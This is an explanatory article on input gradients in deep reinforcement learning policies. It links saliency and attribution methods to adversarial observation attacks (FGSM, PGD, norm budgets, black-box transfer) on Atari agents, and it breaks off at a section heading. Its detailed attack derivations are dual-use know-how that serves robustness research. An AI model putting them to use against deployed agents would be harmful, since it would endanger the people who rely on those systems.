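# Input gradients in reinforcement learning policies: how attribution connects to adversarial attack and defence

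## What are input gradients, attributions and adversarial perturbations of a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Its input may be a game screen, a camera image or a list of sensor readings, and its output is an action or a score for each possible action. Because the network is differentiable, anyone who has its weights can compute the input gradient, which is the set of derivatives that measure how fast a given output changes as each number in the input changes.

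Researchers use the input gradient for attribution and for attack. Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output, usually so that a person can understand why the agent acted as it did. An attack searches for a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the agent act badly. Both were first applied to image classifiers and, a few years later, to agents. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) drew gradient maps for agents that play Atari games, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to make such agents lose.

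### An agent that plays Atari

The Atari player is the standard example in this field. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design, the deep Q-network (DQN), on seven games using only the screen and the score. The emulator produces colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84, and the network receives the last four frames as a stack. The stack contains 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues scale to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The frames are stacked because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

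This stack is the agent's observation, written $s$. An observation can contain less information than the state, which is the full condition of the world (here, everything in the emulator's memory). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, but many papers on Atari use "state" for both.

At each step the agent takes an action $a$, one of between 4 and 18 joystick moves in the games that Mnih and colleagues tried, and receives a reward $r$, the change in the game score. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

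$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is the function that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. Three further quantities describe how well things stand under a policy:

- The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ at $s$ and following the policy from then on.
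- The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks this action too.
- The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice.

A DQN outputs an estimate of $Q$ for each action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Other algorithms, such as A3C and TRPO, train a network that outputs action probabilities. The logits of such a network are the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities.

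In either design, the chosen action depends on a comparison between scores. The action margin is the score of the chosen action minus the score of a rival, and it can be very small. Wang and colleagues found that, after training on the game Seaquest, the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 in $Q$ on average, while the average state value was about 15. An error of well under one per cent in the network's estimates is then enough to change the chosen action.

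### The input gradient and the policy gradient

The similar phrase "policy gradient" refers to a training method. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes policy-gradient methods as learning a policy directly by adjusting its weights $\theta$ to increase the expected total reward. They use the derivative of this expected reward with respect to $\theta$, which has one entry per weight.

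The input gradient holds the weights fixed and asks about the observation. For a chosen output $f$ it is

$$\nabla_s f(s) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_d} \right)$$

with one entry per input number, so $d = 28{,}224$ for the Atari agent. Wang and colleagues use both derivatives in the same paper: their training update contains $\nabla_\theta Q$, and their pictures plot $|\nabla_s V|$. On the page only the subscript tells them apart, and slips occur. Huang and colleagues, describing an attack that ranks pixels by their influence, print $\theta$ in a place where only the derivative with respect to the input makes sense.

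### Attributions

An attribution gives each input feature $i$ a score $\phi_i$ for its contribution to the output $f(s)$, which may be a $Q$-value, a logit or $V$. A saliency map shows these scores drawn over the frame. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives, while perturbation-based methods alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

The plain gradient is the simplest:

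$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i} \right|$$

or the same quantity with its sign kept. Researchers also call it Jacobian saliency, and the survey by Cheng and colleagues credits Wang and colleagues with extending it to deep reinforcement learning. Their network had one branch for $V$ and another for the advantage, and they wanted to see what each relied on. In the racing game Enduro the map for $V$ lit up along the road, above all near the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The map for the advantage was almost blank on an open road and lit up when a car was directly ahead, which is when steering matters. These are two frames chosen to illustrate a point, so they show what such a map looks like more than how often it is right.

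A gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to how much a feature contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, describes the standard failure, in which a feature that changed the output a great deal can have a gradient near zero because $f$ is locally flat. Gradient times input, $\phi_i = s_i \, \partial f / \partial s_i$, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, so a black pixel, whose value is zero, always scores zero, even if it affects the output.

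SmoothGrad deals with a different trouble, that raw gradient maps are noisy. It averages the gradient over many copies of the observation with random noise $\xi$ of spread $\sigma$ added:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)} \left[ \frac{\partial f(s+\xi)}{\partial s_i} \right]$$

In this signed form, the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of $f$. Many implementations average absolute values instead, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values also removes the signs needed to use the map as a direction to move in.

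Integrated gradients replaces the derivative at one point with an average along a path. It needs a baseline $s'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black screen, and it follows the straight line from $s'$ to $s$:

$$\phi_i = (s_i - s'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(s' + \alpha (s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i} \, d\alpha$$

Its main attraction is completeness: the scores add up to the change in output,

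$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(s) - f(s').$$

The proof uses the chain rule. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ changes along the line at the rate $\sum_i (s_i - s'_i)\,\partial f/\partial s_i$. Integrating the whole sum gives the total change in $f$, and integrating each term gives one score, so the scores add up to the total change. In practice, programs approximate the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

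The toy function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 x_2$, from Sarpong and Commey, shows how these methods differ. At the point $(1,1)$, the plain gradient is $(1,1)$, and so is gradient times input, whose scores sum to 2 although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$, and $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$, where only the second feature differs. Both sum correctly to 1, and both are valid relative to their baselines, so a saliency map is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. In a game, for example, a black baseline gives an empty patch of black background a score of zero, even if the policy steers towards it because no enemy is there.

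Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, turned to perturbation because they found Jacobian maps of agents hard to interpret. Their method blurs a small round region of the current frame, centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and runs the network again. The score for that location is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac12 \, \lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits, $I$ the original sequence of frames and $I'$ the same sequence with the blur in its last frame. A parallel formula with $V$ in place of the logits gives a map for the value estimate. Blurring the ball in Pong leaves the policy with less exact information about where the ball is, a change with a clear meaning, while a step along the raw gradient usually produces speckle. The two families are closer than they look. Greydanus and colleagues note that their difference of logits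 approximates a derivative in one particular direction, the direction of the blur. The price is computation: on their 80 by 80 frames, with one score for every fifth pixel in each direction, a map takes some 256 extra runs of the network, against a single backward pass for the gradient.

Their score counts any change in the logits, including changes unrelated to the action in question. SARFA, introduced in *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), combines measures of specificity and relevance. Specificity is the drop $\Delta p$ in the chosen action's share $P$ of a softmax over $Q$-values when the feature is altered. Relevance is a similarity $K$, between 0 and 1, that is high when the alteration leaves the relative standing of the other actions unchanged. The final score is the harmonic mean $2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$, which is low if either part is low.

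None of these definitions guarantees that a map is a reliable guide to the policy.

### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\eta$ that an attacker adds to the observation, so that the policy receives $s + \eta$ instead of $s$. It affects the environment only through the agent's actions. In one of the Pong examples from Huang and colleagues, the perturbation amounts to a false ball below the real one, and the agent misses the real ball and loses the point. Other attacks target the agent's rewards or the dynamics of its world (the rules by which actions lead to new states), or work through the behaviour of an opponent inside the game, but these are separate subjects with different methods.

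Without a limit on $\eta$ the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the screen altogether. The limit is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and it depends on a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use for images:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |\eta_i|$. Every pixel may change, each by at most $\epsilon$.
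- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}$. It can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of entries that change at all, by however much.

Carlini and Wagner add that no such distance perfectly measures what a person would notice. In reinforcement learning, the choice of distance tends to depend on the type of observation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes $\ell_\infty$ as common for image tasks such as Atari and $\ell_2$ as often preferable for physical readings.

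The same $\epsilon$ can allow very different changes under different norms. Huang and colleagues set each attack's budget to the size, under its norm, of a change of $\epsilon$ to every entry. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 28,224 entries, the budget is a change of up to 0.001 per entry under $\ell_\infty$ and a Euclidean length of 0.168 under $\ell_2$. They used $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute changes, in place of $\ell_0$, which gives a budget of about 28, enough to turn 28 entries from black to white. The $\ell_\infty$ attack alone cut the agent's score by half or more in many of their tests. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image at the usual 8 bits per pixel, so this attacker must be able to alter the numbers after that stage, which a sticker on a camera lens could not do.

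### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who designed it for image classifiers. It takes one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the target $y$. To raise the loss, the attacker changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, brightening it if its derivative is positive and darkening it if its derivative is negative.

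Unlike a classifier, a policy has no correct label to serve as $y$, so Huang and colleagues used the action the policy rated highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. Raising the loss then makes that action less likely. A DQN takes the action with the largest $Q$-value, and a tiny change in the input almost never alters which one is largest, so the gradient of that choice is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore passed the $Q$-values through a softmax to compute the attack, while the agent still chose actions as before. For the other norms, they rescaled the gradient itself to the allowed length under $\ell_2$, and under $\ell_1$ they pushed the entries with the largest derivatives to their limits until the perturbation reached the total allowed size.

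FGSM treats the loss as if it were a straight line over the whole step. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$s^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big( s^{k} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} J(\theta, s^{k}, y)\big) \Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the result back inside the budget around the original $s$. Under $\ell_\infty$, it clips any entry that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. Attackers often try several random starting points within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper, calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

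PGD's reputation rests largely on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They measured the loss on single images, using classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. An agent's return depends on a long chain of observations, so their experiment does not test whether PGD comes close to the largest reduction in return that an attacker could cause.

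### White-box and black-box access

Every formula above needs the gradient of the victim's network. A white-box attacker can compute it because they know the architecture and all the weights. A black-box attacker does not know the weights, but has two main options. They can query the network on chosen inputs and observe the outputs, without using gradients. They can also train a substitute network, compute the perturbation on it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation that fools one network to fool another trained for the same task.

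Huang and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations transfer between Atari agents when the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. In one setting, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training algorithm but not the random initialisation of its weights. In the other, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. Both attackers could train their own agents in the same game. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games even perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm significantly lowered the victim's score. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives only partial protection. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access from the start because an attacker could use a substitute model in this way.

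## Why does one gradient serve both explanation and attack?

Attribution and attack both depend on how a policy's choice would change if its observation changed a little. For small changes, the input gradient measures this for every feature at once. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this common dependence may explain the observed connection between adversarial examples and gradient-based explanations. A short calculation makes the connection precise and shows which attributions match which attacks.

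### The most damaging small change

Write the action margin of the chosen action $a$ over a rival $a'$ as $m(s) = f_a(s) - f_{a'}(s)$, and its input gradient as $g = \nabla_s m(s)$. The rival overtakes once $m$ falls below zero. To first order, a perturbation $\eta$ changes the margin to

$$m(s+\eta) \approx m(s) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as negative as the budget allows. The best perturbation depends on the norm:

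- Under $\ell_\infty$, every entry can move by up to $\epsilon$ whatever the others do. The attacker moves each one by the full $\epsilon$ against its derivative, so $\eta = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$, and the margin falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is FGSM applied to the margin.
- Under $\ell_2$, the best use of a fixed length is to point straight against the gradient, $\eta = -\epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$. The margin falls by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$.
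- Under $\ell_1$, a unit of change costs the same wherever it goes, so the attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest $|g_i|$. The margin falls by $\epsilon \max_i |g_i|$.
- Under $\ell_0$, with $k$ entries to change, the attacker picks the $k$ largest values of $|g_i|$, provided that all entries have equal room to move. On a screen they don't, since a black pixel can only get brighter. The attacker then ranks each pixel by $|g_i|$ times the distance it can travel in the harmful direction.

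For $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ the worst fall is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is

$$\lVert g \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le 1} \sum_i g_i \eta_i .$$

The dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are each other's duals and $\ell_2$ is its own. $\ell_0$, the number of changed entries, is not a true norm because doubling a change leaves the count the same, so an $\ell_0$ attack needs a separate limit on the size of each change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the dual-norm result for a classifier's loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They explain that the dual norm appears because the attacker can match each coordinate of the perturbation to the gradient, so that the small effects add up instead of cancelling.

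Dividing the margin by the dual norm estimates the smallest budget that changes the action:

$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{m(s)}{\lVert \nabla_s m(s) \rVert_*}.$$

A policy is therefore easy to attack at $s$ if its margin is small, if its gradient is large, or both.

Attackers usually differentiate a loss instead of a margin. For the cross-entropy loss that Huang and colleagues used, $J = -\log \pi(a|s)$, the gradient is

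$$\nabla_s J = -\sum_{a' \neq a} \pi(a'|s)\, \nabla_s m_{a'}(s),$$

where $m_{a'}$ is the margin over rival $a'$. This is a weighted mix of margin gradients in which the most probable rivals count most. With two actions there is only one margin, and FGSM produces the same perturbation from the loss as from the margin. With 18 joystick moves, FGSM on the loss pushes towards several rivals at once and may not be the best attack in favour of any single one.

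### A policy with four inputs

The formulas are exact for a linear margin because it has no higher-order terms. As an example, let $m(s) = w \cdot s + b$, with $w = (2, -1, 0.4, -0.1)$ and $b = -0.2$, where the observation is four sensor readings, $s = (0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.4)$. The margin is $1 + 0 + 0.08 - 0.04 - 0.2 = 0.84$, and its gradient is $w$ everywhere.

The absolute weights sum to 3.5, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack brings the margin to zero at $\epsilon = 0.84/3.5 = 0.24$. The Euclidean length of $w$ is about 2.27, so an $\ell_2$ attack needs a perturbation of length about 0.37. An attacker who can change only one reading picks feature 1 and must move it by $0.84/2 = 0.42$.

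| Feature | Weight | Reading | Gradient times input | Removed by the $\ell_\infty$ attack | Removed by the $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.480 | 0.650 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| Sum | | | 1.04 | 0.840 | 0.840 |

Each entry in the $\ell_\infty$ column is $\epsilon |g_i|$, which is the plain-gradient saliency of the margin multiplied by $\epsilon$. In this column, the explanation and the attack are therefore the same list of numbers up to scale. The $\ell_2$ column is proportional to $g_i^2$, so it ranks the features in the same order but concentrates more on the top one.

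Gradient times input, by contrast, gives feature 2 a score of zero, even though that feature supplies 0.24 of the 0.84 that the $\ell_\infty$ attack removes. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different changes. The attribution measures the change from a baseline of zeros to $s$. Feature 2 is zero in both, so it contributes $w_2(s_2 - 0) = 0$. The attack changes $s$ to a perturbed copy in which feature 2 is 0.24, which contributes $-1 \times 0.24$. The same mismatch can arise with the false ball in Pong. Someone who used gradient times input to decide which parts of the screen to protect would leave out any black pixels that the attacker brightened.

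The allowed range of each input also matters. The $\ell_\infty$ attack pushes feature 3 from 0.2 to −0.04, which might be a valid sensor reading but not a valid pixel value. If the attacker had to stop at zero, changing feature 3 would reduce the margin by 0.08 instead of 0.096, and a margin of 0.016 would remain.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this model because the model is linear. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

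### The effect of many inputs

Small changes to many inputs can have a large combined effect. Suppose that each of the $d$ inputs changes by $\pm\epsilon$ and that all the derivatives have the same magnitude $c$. The worst pattern of signs makes every change push the margin in the same direction, moving it by $\epsilon c d$. A random pattern moves the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\epsilon c \sqrt{d}$, because most of the effects cancel. The worst pattern therefore moves the margin by $\sqrt{d}$ times that standard deviation, which is 168 times for the Atari agent, with $d = 28{,}224$. One gradient computation finds the worst pattern, which an attacker trying random patterns would in practice never come near.

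When the derivatives differ in size, the ratio becomes $\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$, which is at most $\sqrt{d}$. In the four-input example, it is only 1.54.

Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument. They held the average weight size fixed, so the worst-case effect grew in proportion to $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate to account for how programmers usually initialise networks, with weights whose typical size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. Random noise then has the same effect at any resolution, but the worst-case effect grows like $\sqrt{d}$. With 28,224 such weights feeding one output, a change of 0.001 per pixel moves the output by 0.168 in the worst case and typically by about 0.001 at random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for a wide class of feedforward networks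 at initialisation. In their experiments on image classifiers, it persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

Experiments on agents also show a large gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the two at equal $\ell_\infty$ budgets on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, on four Atari games. The last column gives the range over four FGSM attacks with different objectives.

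| Game | $\epsilon$ | Score without noise | Score with random noise | Score under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 47 to 193 |
| Pong | 0.008 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 80 to 183 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 529 |

In Pong, the attack took the agent from winning every point to losing every point, at a budget where random noise did not lower its score. The Space Invaders score suggests that random noise is not always harmless. The earlier paper *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected a Pong agent, but noise of 0.05 or more severely degraded its play. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels.

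The dimension argument is weaker for policies with few sensor inputs. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses a lunar lander with 8 inputs and a highway driving task with 25. For these, $\sqrt{d}$ is 2.8 and 5, so a worst-case perturbation can't have much more effect on a linear margin than an unlucky random one. Such policies can still be fragile, but the cause must be steep gradients or thin margins rather than the number of inputs.

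### Integrated gradients from an observation to its attacked copy

The results so far rely on a linear approximation. Integrated gradients connect attribution and attack without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method and proved completeness for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks with ReLU units (these pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero). Take the clean observation $s$ as the baseline and the perturbed observation $s + \eta$ as the input:

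$$\phi_i = \eta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(s + \alpha\eta)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = m(s+\eta) - m(s).$$

The scores add up exactly to the attack's effect on the margin, however nonlinear the network is between the clean and attacked inputs. If the gradient barely changes between them, then $\phi_i \approx g_i \eta_i$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack this is $-\epsilon |g_i|$, which is the saliency map scaled by $-\epsilon$.

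Sarpong and Commey point out that every path between the same two inputs gives the same total, but the split among features can differ from path to path. For example, integrating along the bent path that PGD took could assign the damage to different pixels than integrating along the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles in the function and have equal values.

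Using an adversarial example as the baseline can also improve an explanation. The method in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) integrates gradients between an adversarial example and the original input. This compares the original with a nearby input that the model treats differently, whereas a black-image baseline may resemble nothing the model has seen.

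Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built training objectives on the completeness identity. They wanted image classifiers whose attributions stay stable when the image changes imperceptibly. For an input $x$ with loss $\ell(x)$, their general objective is to minimise

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x} S\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\big).$$

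Here $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ is the list of integrated-gradient scores for the change in loss from $x$ to $x'$, $S$ measures the size of the list, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Different choices of $S$ give familiar and new methods:

- If $S$ adds the scores with their signs and $\lambda = 1$, completeness turns the penalty into $\max \ell(x') - \ell(x)$. The whole objective becomes $\max \ell(x')$, which is exactly the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.
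- If $S$ uses absolute scores and a single gradient evaluation stands in for the integral, the objective becomes a penalty on the input gradient.
- If $S$ adds absolute scores and the integral stays, the result is a new method, IG-NORM. A variant called IG-SUM-NORM replaces the loss at $x$ with the loss at $x'$, so that training covers robust predictions too.

The first case shows that ordinary adversarial training already controls attributions, but only their sum. Large positive and negative scores can cancel, so the loss may stay steady while the attributions change completely. Summing absolute values instead prevents this. For a linear classifier with a standard loss and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, Chen and colleagues proved that the signed and absolute versions coincide. As the four-input example shows, under the worst perturbation every feature's change moves the margin in the same direction,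 so no scores cancel.

The experiments used four image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. The stability test applied an attack that changes the saliency map but not the predicted class, and measured how many of the most important pixels stayed the same. On flowers, the top 1,000 pixels overlapped by 8% for an ordinary network, 56% after adversarial training and 66% after IG-SUM-NORM. Under an attack on the prediction, accuracy for the same three networks was 0%, 42% and 47%. On the other three datasets, IG-SUM-NORM also kept more of the top pixels than adversarial training did, but its accuracy under attack was about 3 to 6 percentage points lower.

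The optimisation was also incomplete. When IG-NORM training on digits stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the method's second derivatives, which can be numerically unstable in deep networks. They trained all their models on fixed, labelled images, so the experiments do not show whether the objectives work for policies.

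### What a saliency map leaves out

An attacker who has the full gradient as signed numbers can compute every first-order attack above. A picture of the gradient usually contains less information, because programs often draw absolute values and rescale each map so that its largest value has full brightness.

Without the signs, an attacker who changes a single pixel can simply try both directions, but one who changes all 28,224 entries has to guess, and random guesses typically have the same effect as random noise.

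Rescaling removes the size of the gradient, so a gradient of $(2, -1, 0.4, -0.1)$ and one a hundred times smaller produce the same picture. If both policies have a margin of 0.84, the first changes its action at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.24 and the second only at 24. The picture also leaves out the margin, so a bright map alone isn't enough to tell that a policy is fragile.

The choice of which output to differentiate also matters. In a network that splits each action-value into a state value and an advantage, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, the state value is the same for all actions, so it cancels when one action's value is subtracted from another's. A gradient map of one action's $Q$-value can therefore highlight a feature that raises or lowers every action's value equally. Changing that feature alone changes the estimated state value but not the chosen action. A person asking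 why the agent went left instead of right and an attacker trying to make it go right both need the gradient of the difference between the two actions' $Q$-values.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear approximation becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes within the perturbation budget. In a smooth network, the first neglected term is $\tfrac12 \eta^\top H \eta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. A network of linear layers and ReLU units is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active, but its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. Two nearly identical frames can therefore have quite different saliency maps, and an FGSM step computed before a jump may point the wrong way after it. PGD reduces this problem by taking smaller steps.

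Evidence from classifiers suggests that the linear approximation is often accurate enough for attack. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a digit classifier's logits along the FGSM direction and found that they were almost linear over long stretches, with the wrong answer stable over a wide range of $\epsilon$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms closely predicted how vulnerable their networks were. The evidence for policies is mixed. In the 2021 comparison on Atari, ten-step PGD left Qbert and BeamRider agents with higher scores than FGSM did, so the extra steps did not help the attacker in those games. However, Mohan and colleagues describe earlier work in which iterative attacks on agents often outperformed single-step ones. None of these game scores measures curvature directly, because an attack can fully succeed in raising its loss and still lead the agent to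 an action that barely lowers its score.

Flat regions cause problems for both explanation and attack. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, and FGSM has no direction to follow, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Integrated gradients from the baseline $x = 0$ attribute the full output of 1 to $x$. Zero derivatives also occur in trained agents. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) shows an FGSM perturbation for a DQN agent playing Pong, with grey patches where the sign of the loss gradient is zero.

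The softmax function adds flatness of its own. With two actions, the gradient of the chosen action's probability is

$$\nabla_s \pi(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,\big(1 - \pi(a|s)\big)\, \nabla_s m(s).$$

The factor multiplying the margin's gradient is 0.25 when the margin between logits is zero and about 0.0066 when it is 5. A gradient map of the probability is therefore about 38 times fainter for the confident policy, even if its logits are just as sensitive to the input. In exact arithmetic, the gradient's signs stay the same, so the FGSM direction does too. In a computer, very small derivatives can round to zero, and the attack then fails even if the policy is not robust. Attackers can avoid this by differentiating the margin instead of the probability.

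### The first systematic test on policies

Mohan and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration that these attacks work on reinforcement learning policies. The attacks' success on classifiers, which learn from a fixed dataset, did not guarantee that they would work on policies. An agent's training data depend on its actions, so two agents that learn the same game could rely on quite different features.

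Huang and colleagues trained policies on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), using the same network architecture throughout. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. For some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy qualified. They then attacked these policies with FGSM under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets and averaged the total reward over ten runs of each policy.

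All three kinds of policy were vulnerable in all four games, in many cases even at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, while TRPO and A3C policies seemed more resistant. Each combination of game and algorithm had at most three policies, so the ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the finding that all three are vulnerable.

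At equal $\epsilon$ the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage. The first-order formulas suggest why. With the matched budgets of $\epsilon$, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon d$ for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, the predicted falls in the margin are

$$\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 \;\le\; \epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \lVert g \rVert_2 \;\le\; \epsilon d \max_i |g_i| .$$

The three attacks would lower the margin equally only if all derivatives had the same magnitude. If a few pixels matter much more than the rest, the $\ell_1$ attack can use its whole budget on them. In the four-input example with $\epsilon = 0.24$, the three attacks would lower the margin by 0.84, 1.09 and 1.92. The prediction is weaker for a real screen because pixel values are limited, and changing a pixel from black to white is too large a step for the linear approximation to be reliable. Even so, we would expect the result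 if the policies' gradients are concentrated on a small part of the screen, such as the area around the ball.

The attacks also transferred between policies. The linear view helps explain this, because a perturbation can work without closely matching the victim's gradient. Suppose all derivatives have equal magnitude and the substitute's gradient has the same sign as the victim's in a fraction $q$ of the entries. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation computed on the substitute then achieves $2q - 1$ times the full effect on the victim. If 60% of the signs agree, the attacker gets 20% of the full effect, which for an Atari observation is still about 34 times the standard deviation of a random pattern's effect.

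Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that gradient signs agree across networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, each close to a linear model fitted to the same data. They tested this by attacking a deep digit classifier and passing the altered images to two simpler models. When a linear softmax classifier and the deep network both misclassified an image, they made the same mistake 84.6% of the time. For a strongly nonlinear model, whose units respond only near particular inputs, the figure was 54.3%. Shared linear behaviour therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the transfer of attacks between classifiers.

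The Atari results don't include a comparable measurement of sign agreement, but the pattern of transfer fits the same explanation. Huang and colleagues found that, for most combinations of game and algorithm, $\ell_1$ perturbations kept almost all of their effect when transferred between policies trained with different algorithms. These perturbations change only a few pixels by large amounts, so the substitute's gradient only needs to match the victim's in which pixels matter most and in the sign at those pixels.

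## Which gradient matters when an agent acts over many steps?

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but an attack on an agent can change the action without lowering the return. The two best actions for the Seaquest agent of Wang and colleagues had nearly equal $Q$-values, so swapping them once would reduce the return by only about 0.3% if the estimates are right.

In a DQN, the action margin helps to determine how small a perturbation can flip the action. If the $Q$-values are accurate, the margin is also the return lost by the flip. The easiest flips tend to lose the least return, so an attacker who wants to lower the return needs an action that is both bad and reachable with the allowed perturbation.

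### The return-weighted gradient

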